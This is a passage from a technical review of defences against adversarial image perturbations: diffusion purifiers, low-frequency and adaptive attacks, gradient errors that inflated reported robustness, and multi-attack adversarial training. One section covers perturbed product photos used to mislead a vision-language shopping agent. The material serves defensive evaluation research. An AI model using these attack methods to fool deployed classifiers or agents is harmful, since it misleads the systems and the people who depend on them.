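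The phase limit preserves coarse shifts in the same way. Moving a 32-pixel-wide image sideways by one pixel changes the phase of a wave with one cycle across the image by 2π/32, or 0.196 radians. A limit of 0.2 radians therefore lets the model move that wave back by about one pixel. If an attack has moved it by three pixels, about two pixels of the shift must remain.

The copied amplitudes also bypass both the noise and the network, so an attacker can target a part of the system that has no randomness. Pei and colleagues do not report any attack restricted to the copied frequencies.

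### MANI-Pure's uneven noise

FreqPure changes only the reconstruction, while *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also changes the noise that the purifier adds at the start. The paper plots the spectra of attacked images and of perturbations from several common attacks. The attacked images matched clean ones at low and middle frequencies and diverged at high ones. The perturbations had most of their strength at high frequencies, in proportions that varied with the attack. Comparing attacked and clean images has the same limitation as FreqPure's measure, because a perturbation stands out most at frequencies where the image is weak. The perturbation spectra are better evidence because they measure the perturbations directly, although the paper shows them only as curves, without percentages.

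From these spectra, Huang, Wu and colleagues concluded that a purifier should add more noise where the image is weak. MANI-Pure divides the attacked image's spectrum into bands, eight in the best setting, and computes the average amplitude Mᵢ of each. It gives band i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀),

where γ controls how strongly the method favours weak bands and ε₀ prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel. The purifier multiplies white noise by this map, pixel by pixel, adds the result to the image and then uses FreqPure's reconstruction.

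If the noise really had a different power N in each band, and the model knew this, the gain would become

ᾱS / (ᾱS + (1 − ᾱ)N).

Adding less noise at low frequencies would preserve more of the image's structure, but also more of any smooth perturbation. Adding more noise at high frequencies would remove more fine detail from both the image and the perturbation.

However, multiplying white noise by a pixel map does not give it a different power in each band. The expected power of the product at frequency (u, v) is

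E|N[u, v]|² = Σₘ Σₙ W[m, n]²,

which is the same for every u and v. As written, MANI-Pure distributes the noise unevenly over the picture and leaves its average spectrum flat. The map also can't follow objects or edges, because it comes from average amplitudes, which contain no information about position. Huang, Wu and colleagues report that their noise resembles adversarial perturbations more closely than uniform noise does, with a statistical distance of 0.16 compared with 0.50. That could reflect the overall distribution of noise strengths and need not mean that the noise matches the perturbations' frequencies.

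Their CIFAR-10 results used the vision-language model CLIP as the classifier.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | 2.15% | 0.00% |
| DiffPure | 86.52% | 85.55% | 85.35% |
| FreqPure | 91.77% | 90.17% | 90.82% |
| MANI-Pure | 94.14% | 91.02% | 92.19% |

Most of the improvement over DiffPure comes from FreqPure's copying. The uneven noise adds about 1 point under PGD and 2.4 points on clean images. On ImageNet at 4/255, MANI-Pure had 67.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 66.0% for a plain diffusion purifier in the same test.

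The attacks were too weak to establish how robust these purifiers are. PGD took 10 steps with 10 gradients per step, and AutoAttack ran in its standard version, which is meant for defences without randomness. PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only 1 point below its clean accuracy, compared with 33 points in Pei and colleagues' 200-step test, which used a different classifier.

### Attacks on amplitude and phase

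Amerehi and Healy tested DiffPure (t* = 0.15) on ImageNet images against attacks that work directly on the Fourier transform. Their amplitude attack multiplies the strength of each wave by an optimised factor, their phase attack adds an optimised angle to each wave's phase, and their pixel attack adds an ordinary perturbation. The attacks limit the change with a penalty on the ℓ2 distance from the original image instead of a fixed budget. Each arrow in the table goes from accuracy without the purifier to accuracy with it.

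| Classifier | Clean images, purified | Pixel attack | Amplitude attack | Phase attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 1.2% → 64.3% | 13.0% → 67.1% | 12.7% → 67.0% |
| ViT-B, a transformer | 76.0% | 0.2% → 74.5% | 1.9% → 74.7% | 1.9% → 75.0% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 78.8% | 0.1% → 77.3% | 0.0% → 77.3% | 0.0% → 77.4% |

The purifier removed nearly all the effect of the attacks on the two transformers. Most of the errors that remain on these models also occur when clean images are purified. But the attacks don't appear to have been adaptive, since the loss that Amerehi and Healy minimise includes the classifier but not the purifier.

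This also affects the comparison with adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 29.5% accuracy under the pixel attack and about 49% under the other two, well below the purified accuracy. But if the attacker had full gradients for the adversarially trained network and ignored the purifier, the test was easier for the purifier.

Removing high frequencies can't be the only reason the purifier works, because the perturbations for the two transformers lay mainly at middle and low frequencies. On a 256-pixel picture, the Gaussian gain at t* = 0.15 stays above one half up to about 38 cycles, so much of such a perturbation should survive. The size penalty keeps these perturbations close to the smallest that work, so a partial reduction or a slight change elsewhere in the picture may be enough to restore the correct answer.

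For ResNet-50, purified accuracy was slightly higher under amplitude and phase attacks than under pixel attacks. One might expect the reverse, because changing every wave's amplitude by the same percentage, or turning every phase by the same angle, gives a perturbation with the image's own spectrum, which a purifier mostly preserves. But the amplitude and phase attacks had also been less successful before purification, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the spectrum.

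### Suppressing a perturbation without restoring the image

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped how purifiers respond to small changes at each pixel. They randomly added +16/255 or −16/255 to every pixel value, purified the noisy image ten times and averaged the outputs. They did this for five noise patterns and compared each average with the average for the same image without added noise. They call a location purified if its output never changed by more than 2/255. They call it smooth if its output changed by more than that, but always in the same direction, whether the added noise was positive or negative. They call every other location sensitive, meaning that an attacker may still be able to use it.

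Wang, Zheng and colleagues found many smooth locations and fewer purified ones, and concluded that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation. More often, the output moves in the same direction whatever the sign of the noise. "Smooth" here describes the response at a single location, not spatial frequency. They did not measure responses by frequency band, so their maps can't confirm or refute the Gaussian gain.

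Some of the smooth locations may also be artifacts of the method. An average of ten purifications still contains some randomness, and all five comparisons use the same baseline. If that baseline is too low at some pixel, all five differences there tend to be positive. Even if the purifier ignored the added noise, the five differences would agree in sign at about a third of locations, although the threshold of 2/255 would exclude some of these. Yuezhang and Wei's distances more firmly support the conclusion that purifiers do not restore the original.

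The maps help explain why some attacks on purifiers fail. These attacks compute gradients as if the defence returned its input unchanged. That approximation suits blurring and JPEG compression, which change a clean image little. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, and at 4/255 an attack using the approximation succeeded on only 15.8% of images protected by DiffPure. An attack using gradients from a small diffusion purifier succeeded on 63.6%.

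In the Gaussian model, the correct gradient is the classifier's gradient multiplied by the gain g at each frequency. The shortcut in effect sets g to 1 everywhere, so the attacker puts much of the perturbation into fine detail that the purifier will replace. For a classifier whose gradient has a white-noise spectrum on a 32×32 image, the shortcut gives an ℓ2 perturbation with 75% of its energy between 8 and 16 cycles. With the correct gradient, the share is about 44% at t* = 0.1 and 17% at t* = 0.2.

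An adaptive attack on a purifier should therefore shift towards low frequencies even if it isn't designed to, and shift further when the defender adds more noise. Attacks can also be designed to be low-frequency. Wesego and Rooshenas found that a DiffPure variant had 0.0% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack designed this way, while purifiers that use several noise levels were more robust.

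## Low-frequency attacks on purifiers and adversarially trained models

Diffusion purifiers and adversarially trained models have both failed against smooth perturbations. This would be expected if frequency alone decided which attacks a defence stops, because a purifier lets smooth perturbations through almost unchanged, and adversarial training leaves a network relying mainly on the low frequencies where they lie. But most of the tests varied the size of the perturbation or the quality of the attack along with the smoothness.

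### DiffPure's comparison with adversarial training

Purifiers did better in the first comparison across several kinds of attack. Nie and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with DiffPure in front of it on CIFAR-10 against adversarially trained ResNet-50s, whose scores they took from earlier papers. The attacks were AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 1 (twice the usual one) and StAdv, which warps the image slightly. PAT (fourth row of the table) trains a network on perturbations limited by a perceptual distance, which estimates how different two images look to a person.

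| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Training on ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Training on attacks in one norm gave partial protection against the other norm but very little against StAdv, and training on StAdv gave no protection against either norm. DiffPure scored highest in every column, using a single noise level (t* = 0.125) and no training on any attack.

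Small warps spread their energy over a wide range of frequencies, as do norm-bounded perturbations on CIFAR-10. Although the two kinds of attack overlap in frequency, training on either one leaves a network vulnerable to the other, so frequency doesn't explain the trained networks' failures.

DiffPure's lead over adversarial training also depended on weak attacks. Nie and colleagues used adjoint gradients, which turned out to be inaccurate. Attacks on ordinary networks don't need this approximation. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, retested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients. To limit memory use, they saved every intermediate image during purification and recomputed one step at a time during the backward pass. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy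 was 42.75%, compared with the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The best adversarially trained network of that architecture in Nie and colleagues' comparison kept 65.24%, so on ℓ∞ attacks DiffPure goes from 5 points ahead of adversarial training to 22 points behind.

### DiffBreak's low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues went further in *DiffBreak*, correcting the gradients and then changing both the defence and the attack. One fault in earlier code was that rounding made the forward and backward passes call the diffusion model at different diffusion times. On a sample CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual noise level, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. They also found that averaging gradients over more random purifications kept making them steadier up to about 64 purifications, several times the 10 to 20 that earlier attacks had used.

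With the proposed majority vote, DiffPure had 39.45% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 with 10 purified copies and 47.72% with 128.

The new attack makes smooth changes that had to stay within an LPIPS distance of 0.05. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares two images using the internal features of a neural network. The table compares the two attacks under majority voting, with the same number of copies in each row. GDMP is a purifier that uses the input image to guide the reconstruction.

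| Data set and classifier | Purifier | Copies | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 128 | 92.19% | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 8 | 77.02% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S (a transformer) | DiffPure | 8 | 77.34% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
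| ImageNet, DeiT-S (a transformer) | GDMP | 8 | 75.0% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

Each test used 256 images, so DiffPure's 3.13% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to eight images. The number of copies can't explain the gap between the attacks. Comparing the low-frequency result with the 10-copy figure of 39.45% would understate the gap.

The attack also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 to 0.78%, or two correctly classified images. Kassis and colleagues do not make clear whether they tested this network alone or with DiffPure purifying its inputs. If they used DiffPure, the attack defeated the two defences combined.

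### Frequency and size

Kassis and colleagues say the attack succeeds because smooth changes survive the purifier's noise better than pixel-level changes and can be larger before a person notices them. The experiment tests both effects together, because the ℓ∞ attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet), while the low-frequency attack had no such limit.

The size of the perturbation must account for much of the result on the adversarially trained network. Adversarially trained networks of this architecture keep about 60% accuracy or more under AutoAttack, a fairly reliable test of them, at the same cap. A smooth perturbation within the cap can't do more damage than the best perturbation of any frequency within it, so the smooth perturbation must have exceeded the cap on most images.

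The same argument is weaker for purifiers, because a search through random purifications can easily miss a perturbation that works. The low-frequency attack may have exceeded the cap, or it may have found perturbations under the cap that AutoAttack missed. The two attacks also used different optimisers and search spaces. Kassis and colleagues report the perceptual distance of their smooth perturbations but not their ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size, so we can't tell from the results which of these explanations is right.

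The Gaussian gain formula gives a rough estimate of how much smoothness alone helps an attacker. On a 32×32 image at DiffPure's usual noise level, the smoothest waves pass almost intact, while white noise keeps 21% of its energy, or 46% of its amplitude. A white-noise perturbation would have to be about 2.2 times as large as a smooth one for the same amount to survive. On a 256-pixel ImageNet image at t* = 0.15, it would have to be about four times as large. A perceptual limit that allowed changes two to four times as large would therefore help an attacker about as much as smoothness does.

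It is also uncertain how low-frequency the perturbations were. The attack filters the image, and any fine detail the filter removes is part of the perturbation. For example, the Gaussian blur from the section on fixed filters smooths the picture, but it removes almost three times as much amplitude at 13 cycles per image as at 2. Kassis and colleagues show attacked images but no power spectra, so "low-frequency" describes the attack's design rather than a measured property of the perturbations.

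StAdv, which warps images, is a partial control because it has no tight norm limit and its pixel differences need not be smooth. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv with accurate gradients also defeated every purified system they tried, even under majority voting. The warps were hard to notice on CIFAR-10 but visibly spoiled the ImageNet pictures. Nie and colleagues had reported 55.0% robust accuracy against StAdv, so the purifier's early advantage on this attack was also overstated. The result suggests that a purifier can fail against more than one kind of large change. However, it can't isolate the effect of frequency, because large warps produce smoother perturbations than small ones and nobody measured the spectra.

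Gradient errors account for another part of the purifiers' apparent loss of robustness. DiffPure's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 was 70.64%. An attack with accurate gradients lowered it to 48.05% under the same ℓ∞ budget, still with one purification, and the low-frequency attack lowered it to 2.73% under majority voting. About a third of the total drop therefore came from correcting the gradients, without changing the perturbation's frequency or size limit.

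Gradient errors in the evaluations of some purifiers hid almost all of their weakness, which was exposed without a low-frequency attack once the errors were corrected. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but the attack's gradient had not passed through the guidance. Kassis and colleagues corrected this and measured accuracy under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack at 25.78% with majority voting and 2.73% when one misclassified purified copy counted as a failure. Wesego and Rooshenas found a similar fault in the evaluation of CLIPure, which purifies images by optimising them with CLIP. Its two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%, and both fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

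Measured robustness also depends on how successes are counted. Kassis and colleagues' attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so against a single purified copy it can succeed by chance at any of up to 100 steps. Du and colleagues warn that counting the first random success can overstate an attack, so they save the attacked image and test it again. In their test, averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 45.69% to 42.75%. In Kassis and colleagues' test, voting over 128 copies raised it from 35.16% to 47.72%. Voting probably helps partly because it removes these chance successes. Purifiers are still vulnerable to the low-frequency attack, which had to defeat the vote to succeed.

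Perturbations that are not smooth can also survive purification. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* presents perturbations optimised against the purifier and aimed mainly at high frequencies. They remain after purification and still spoil the output of image generators trained on the purified pictures. The paper did not test classifiers.

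### A matched experiment

To isolate the effect of frequency, a test would have to change only the permitted frequency band between attacks. The images, classifier, purifier, noise level, gradient code, optimiser, number of steps, number of random draws and scoring rule would all stay the same. The bands should contain equal numbers of DCT coefficients, as in the 2019 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, and each perturbation should stay inside its band after any sign step or clipping.

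The most informative measurement would be the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that succeeds in each band, with and without the purifier. For a linear classifier, the gain formula predicts that the purifier multiplies the classifier's sensitivity to each wave by g, so the perturbation needed at that frequency grows by a factor of 1/g. On a 32×32 image at t* = 0.1, that factor is about 1.01 at 1 cycle and 3.8 at 16 cycles. If the measured factors were similar across bands, frequency would not explain which perturbations purifiers stop.

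Adversarially trained networks should instead be compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture. In the two-frequency Gaussian example, adversarial training roughly halved the perturbation needed at the low frequency and increased the one needed at the high frequency almost tenfold. Real networks may not match those numbers, but the frequency account predicts that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 will increase robustness much more at high frequencies than at low ones.

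Researchers could then repeat the test with an LPIPS limit in every band. This would show whether smooth perturbations succeed because they pass through the defence or because the perceptual limit lets them be larger. Comparing a smooth attack under LPIPS with an unrestricted attack under ℓ∞ can't distinguish these two explanations.

### TARO and its learned perturbation model

In May 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas reported that a purifier could withstand the low-frequency attack. Their method, TARO (Temporal Adversarial Rectification Optimization), starts from the attacked image and improves it in small steps, 20 of them in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. At each step it adds a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another, and a diffusion model estimates a clean image from each. The low-noise estimate, u_f, keeps fine detail but may also keep some of the perturbation.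 The high-noise estimate, u_c, removes more of the perturbation but can lose details that identify the object. TARO combines them into a target,

u = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

and moves the image towards it. With γ between 0 and 1, the target lies between the two estimates. The best results on ℓ∞ attacks came from γ near 1.4 or 1.5, which goes past the low-noise estimate and exaggerates the detail that the high-noise estimate lacks. A version with three noise levels works in the same way.

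In the Gaussian model, this combination doesn't help against smooth perturbations. The gain on the target is γg_f + (1 − γ)g_c, where g_f and g_c are the gains of the two estimates. The table illustrates this with DiffPure's gains at t* = 0.1 and 0.2 on a 32×32 image.

| Cycles per image | Low-noise gain | High-noise gain | Combined gain, γ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
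| 16 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

At every frequency, the combined target keeps more of the perturbation than the low-noise estimate does. Repeating the step would gradually weaken a perturbation at 16 cycles but leave one at 1 cycle in place. A trained diffusion model isn't linear, so TARO could still remove smooth changes that look unnatural, but its use of several noise levels is no reason to expect that it will.

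The version of TARO that Wesego and Rooshenas scored against the low-frequency attack had additional help. It incorporates their earlier purifier AAOpt, which Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, built around a second learned model. A purifier that uses only a diffusion model asks whether the result looks like a natural image. AAOpt also asks whether the difference between the result and the attacked image looks like an adversarial perturbation. It searches for the image x that minimises

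−log p(x) − λ log q(x − xₐ),

where xₐ is the attacked image, p is the diffusion model's distribution of clean images, q is the learned distribution of perturbations (with the sign reversed, since x − xₐ is what the purifier adds) and λ sets the balance. Learning q requires examples of attacks, so this version gives up one of the advantages of DiffPure, which needs none.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Plain TARO uses two noise levels and no perturbation model.

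| Attack | AAOpt | Plain TARO | TARO with the perturbation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255, approximate gradients | 85.12% | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| PGD, ℓ2 0.5, approximate gradients | 86.40% | 69.21% | 88.19% |
| AutoAttack, full gradients | 85.54% | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| Low-frequency attack | 85.41% | not reported | 90.10% |

Under the low-frequency attack, a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both had 0.0% accuracy, which confirms the weakness that Kassis and colleagues found. AAOpt, which uses one noise level at a time, reached 85.41%, and adding a second noise level raised accuracy by less than a further 5 points. The test used 64 images and averaged three trials, so that last gain is about three images per trial and could be due to chance. Wesego and Rooshenas list settings for plain TARO under this attack but no score, so the effect of several noise levels without the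 perturbation model is unknown.

Another reason for caution is that plain TARO was 19 points less accurate on ℓ2 attacks than on ℓ∞ attacks, although the ℓ2 budget allows less total energy. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are smoother or more spread out, which would fit the frequency account, but they don't measure the spectra. Penalising disagreement between the two noise levels raised ℓ2 accuracy to 88.99% without any perturbation model, so the weakness isn't inherent to using several noise levels.

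The ℓ∞ score may be too high. The PGD tests used a single step to approximate the gradient through the purifier's many steps. When Wesego and Rooshenas used the full gradient with AutoAttack, plain TARO scored only 71.09%. They don't state the norm for that test, but if it was ℓ∞, as in their AutoAttack test of CLIPure, most of the difference between the scores for the two norms disappears once the gradients are accurate.

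The low-frequency evaluation was also lighter than DiffBreak's, averaging 20 purifications where Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10, and covering 64 images per trial instead of 256. Kassis and colleagues found that 20 samples leave noticeably noisy gradients, at least for DiffPure. TARO is harder to differentiate through because each of its steps is itself an optimisation. Wesego and Rooshenas stress the need to follow the gradient through that inner loop and state that the AutoAttack test did so, but they don't say whether the low-frequency test did. The 90.1% is therefore best read as an upper estimate until someone else attacks the system with more samples and full gradients.

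One check doesn't depend on those gradients. Low-frequency perturbations computed against the DiffPure variant reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, but on the same images the other two purifiers, AAOpt and TARO with the perturbation model, kept 93.2% and 94.7%. If the perturbations had succeeded only because smooth changes pass through diffusion purifiers, they should have harmed these two systems more. Knowing the perturbation's typical power P at each frequency would not help a linear purifier much, because its best gain, S/(S + P), stays close to 1 wherever the image's power S is much larger. So the perturbations must have depended on details of the DiffPure variant, or the learned model must have captured more than their spectrum.

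### Low-frequency perturbations without an adaptive attack

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues tested low-frequency perturbations and other kinds under the same ℓ∞ cap. They put a diffusion purifier in front of the shopping agent from their JPEG tests, which runs on a vision-language model. The attacker could again change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. For each page, they prepared five low-frequency perturbations and three optimised to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence.

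The purifier, a version of Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise to the regions where the vision-language model focuses its attention. Lin and colleagues ran it on overlapping 256-pixel tiles to avoid shrinking the page. It kept accuracy at 85.0% under attack and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3 points. Among the simpler filters that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that, including JPEG compression and added noise, the best kept 40.0% under attack.

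Lin and colleagues scored each defence on the most damaging of the eight perturbations for each page, so the low-frequency ones can't have caused errors on more than 15% of pages, despite their large budget. In DiffBreak, by contrast, the attacker optimised the smooth changes through the purifier and reduced its robust accuracy to almost zero. Smoothness alone did not defeat DC, but Lin and colleagues computed all the low-frequency perturbations on the undefended model, which made them a weak test of the defence.

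## Training one system against high- and low-frequency attacks

Training a network on several kinds of attack usually makes it less robust to each kind than training on that kind alone. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on three attacks at once. Its accuracy was 25.7% against ℓ∞ attacks, 30.5% against ℓ2 attacks and 40.0% against StAdv, which slightly warps the image. In the DiffPure comparison, networks trained on just one of these attacks scored 49.0%, 47.8% and 53.9% against the attack they were trained on.

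### Conflicts between attack types

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their model, each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the class label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, whose averages differ only slightly between the classes. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 90% of the time, and there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.

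An ℓ∞ attack with a cap of 0.4 can shift every weak feature to the other class's mean, but it can't change the sign of the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack whose absolute changes sum to at most 2 can reverse that sign, but it can lower the sum of the weak features only from 20 to 18 on average.

| The classifier relies on | Accuracy without attack | Under the ℓ∞ attack | Under the ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
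| The strong feature | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 98% | 2% | 96% |

Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier for this task can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. They prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature away from its usual position. The effect was smaller on real images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training on several attacks usually added 5–10% to the error compared with training on one.

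The conflict also seems stronger in one direction. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network for three epochs on one attack at a time, from a set of 21 that included semantic attacks such as fog, blur and hue changes. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. The result was similar for face recognition in *StyleAT*, where adding ℓ∞ training did not harm robustness to BoundStyle's mostly smooth edits.

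Some of this asymmetry may arise because a network already trained on ℓ∞ attacks has more ℓ∞ robustness to lose. Wang, Wei and colleagues also blame large changes in the network's weights during fine-tuning, which can erase what it learned earlier. If they are right, a better training schedule could remove part of the conflict.

### The cost of ignoring colour

Xie and colleagues explain the conflict between norm-bounded and colour attacks with the same linear approximation used in the account of adversarial training. If g is the loss gradient, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. Small colour changes are confined to a subspace V of the space of images, so a colour change of size η can raise the loss by about η times the length of g's projection onto V. If a network ignores colour completely, this projection is zero.

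The network must still respond to differences between classes. Xie and colleagues assume that some direction u matters for the task and that the gradient must satisfy g · u ≥ C, where C is the required margin. The shortest gradient that does so has length C/‖u‖₂. If the gradient may not have any part in V, only the part of u outside V can help, and the minimum length rises to

C / dist(u, V),

where dist(u, V) is the length of the part of u outside V. Ignoring colour therefore makes the network more sensitive to an ordinary ℓ2 attack.

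For a two-dimensional example, let u = (0.8, 0.6) and C = 1, with the first coordinate as the colour direction. The table compares three gradients that just meet the margin, under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 and a colour attack of size 0.5.

| Gradient (colour, other) | Length | Loss increase, ℓ2 attack | Loss increase, colour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), the shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
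| (0.5, 1.0), a compromise | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1.67), ignores colour | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0 |

The conflict depends on the colour attack being larger than the ℓ2 attack. If both had size 0.1, the colour attack would raise the loss in the first row by only 0.08, less than the ℓ2 attack does. Training against the ℓ2 attack would then limit the damage from both.

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the margin along u is necessary, and that u lies partly inside V and partly outside it. If u lay wholly outside V, ignoring colour would do no harm. The first assumption is doubtful for real colour attacks, which make large changes. The second treats u as fixed, but a network might learn to recognise the same class from features that depend less on colour. The argument therefore gives a reason for the conflict but can't be used to predict its size.

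The proof works for any subspace V and does not depend on frequency. If V contained the low frequencies instead of the colour changes, the same reasoning would show that ignoring low frequencies requires a larger gradient at high frequencies.

### RAMP and MNG with colour attacks

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), an earlier method for training on several attacks, trains the network on whichever of two norm-bounded attacks is more effective on each image. An extra loss term keeps the network's predictions under the two attacks similar, so that it doesn't lose robustness to one while learning the other. RAMP also mixes in the parts of weight updates from ordinary training that point in a similar direction to the adversarial updates.

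*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) introduces MNG, a training method that picks one attack at random for each batch. A second network learns to add noise that makes the classifier more robust, and the classifier learns to give the same answer for the clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image.

Both groups designed their methods for norm-bounded attacks. Xie and colleagues retrained these methods on ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and five colour attacks, including ACE and ReColorAdv. They compared the retrained methods with their own, TaFD (Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling), and with averaging the loss over all seven attacks. The table gives the results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100.

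| Method | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged loss | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP was as robust to ℓ∞ attacks as a network trained only on them, but it had almost no robustness to ACE. MNG was more robust to ACE than RAMP but less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. TaFD did better than MNG on both attacks, but its ℓ∞ accuracy was little more than half of RAMP's.

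The trade-off does not always go the same way for a given method. On CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, RAMP kept 3.3% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 38.4% under ACE. Jiang and Singh had reported 46.0% ℓ∞ accuracy for a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained on norm-bounded attacks alone. With ResNet-34, MNG scored 1.7% under ℓ∞ and 60.2% under ACE, but with MobileViT-XS, a small network that combines convolutions with transformer layers, it scored 40.1% and 40.0%. The first-order argument implies a conflict but not these reversals, so training settings may explain some of the extreme scores.

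Jiang and Singh's own tests also suggest that training against more norms doesn't automatically protect against smooth changes. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on six attacks absent from training. RAMP correctly classified 26.1% of images under all six, compared with 19.1% for ℓ∞ training. But under the attack that added fog, RAMP's accuracy was 40.5%, lower than the 44.7% for ℓ∞ training.

### How TaFD separates the attacks

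TaFD is designed to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. Xie and colleagues based it on a comparison of five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ACE, StAdv and GPGD, which searches for errors among realistic images. They plotted features of the perturbations in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The five attacks formed separate clusters when plotted by frequency features but were largely mixed when plotted by pixel features.

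The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks also formed separate clusters, which shows that the attacks differ in more than whether they use high or low frequencies. TaFD's frequency features include hue and the balance between colour channels, which could help identify a colour attack even if its energy were spread over the same frequencies as another attack's. Telling attacks apart is harder for a deployed system than the plot suggests, because the plot uses the perturbations and a deployed system receives only the attacked image.

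During training, TaFD creates one attacked version of each image for every attack type. It takes the Fourier transform of each version, separates brightness from colour, and measures the share of energy in low, middle and high frequency bands. These shares, together with the hue and colour-balance measurements, describe the attack's typical effect on an image.

TaFD keeps a running average of this description for each attack type and sorts the types into six groups with K-means clustering. With seven attacks, only one pair has to share a group. The clustering repeats every 50 training steps during the first ten epochs, and a matching step keeps the group numbers consistent between rounds. When Xie and colleagues removed the matching step, average robust accuracy fell from 31.9% to 18.1%, because the specialised parts of the network kept receiving different attacks.

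A small convolutional classifier learns to predict the attack's group from the attacked image. Its prediction controls special layers at the start of the network and of each later stage. Each of these layers takes the Fourier transform of its input, which is the image for the first layer and the network's internal features for the others. It applies six smooth masks, which divide the strength of each frequency between six experts (separate sets of convolutional weights). It adds only the output of the expert for the predicted group to the output of an ordinary convolution. During training, the layer uses the attack's true group instead of the prediction.

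Most of TaFD's advantage came from separating the experts. Average robust accuracy was 26.0% without grouping, close to the 25.6% from averaging the losses. Experts without frequency masks reached 29.4%, and adding the masks raised the average to 31.9%. More than half of that last gain came from the ℓ2 attack, where accuracy rose from 23.6% to 33.8%, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. The masks therefore did more than separate fine noise from smooth colour changes.

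### Wider unions and attacks on the router

Xie and colleagues next trained and tested on the five attacks from the cluster plot. These are the CIFAR-100 results with ResNet-34.

| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ACE | StAdv (warps) | GPGD (on-manifold) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged loss | 8.4% | 27.1% | 24.2% | 20.5% | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| RAMP | 24.0% | 38.6% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 18.9% |
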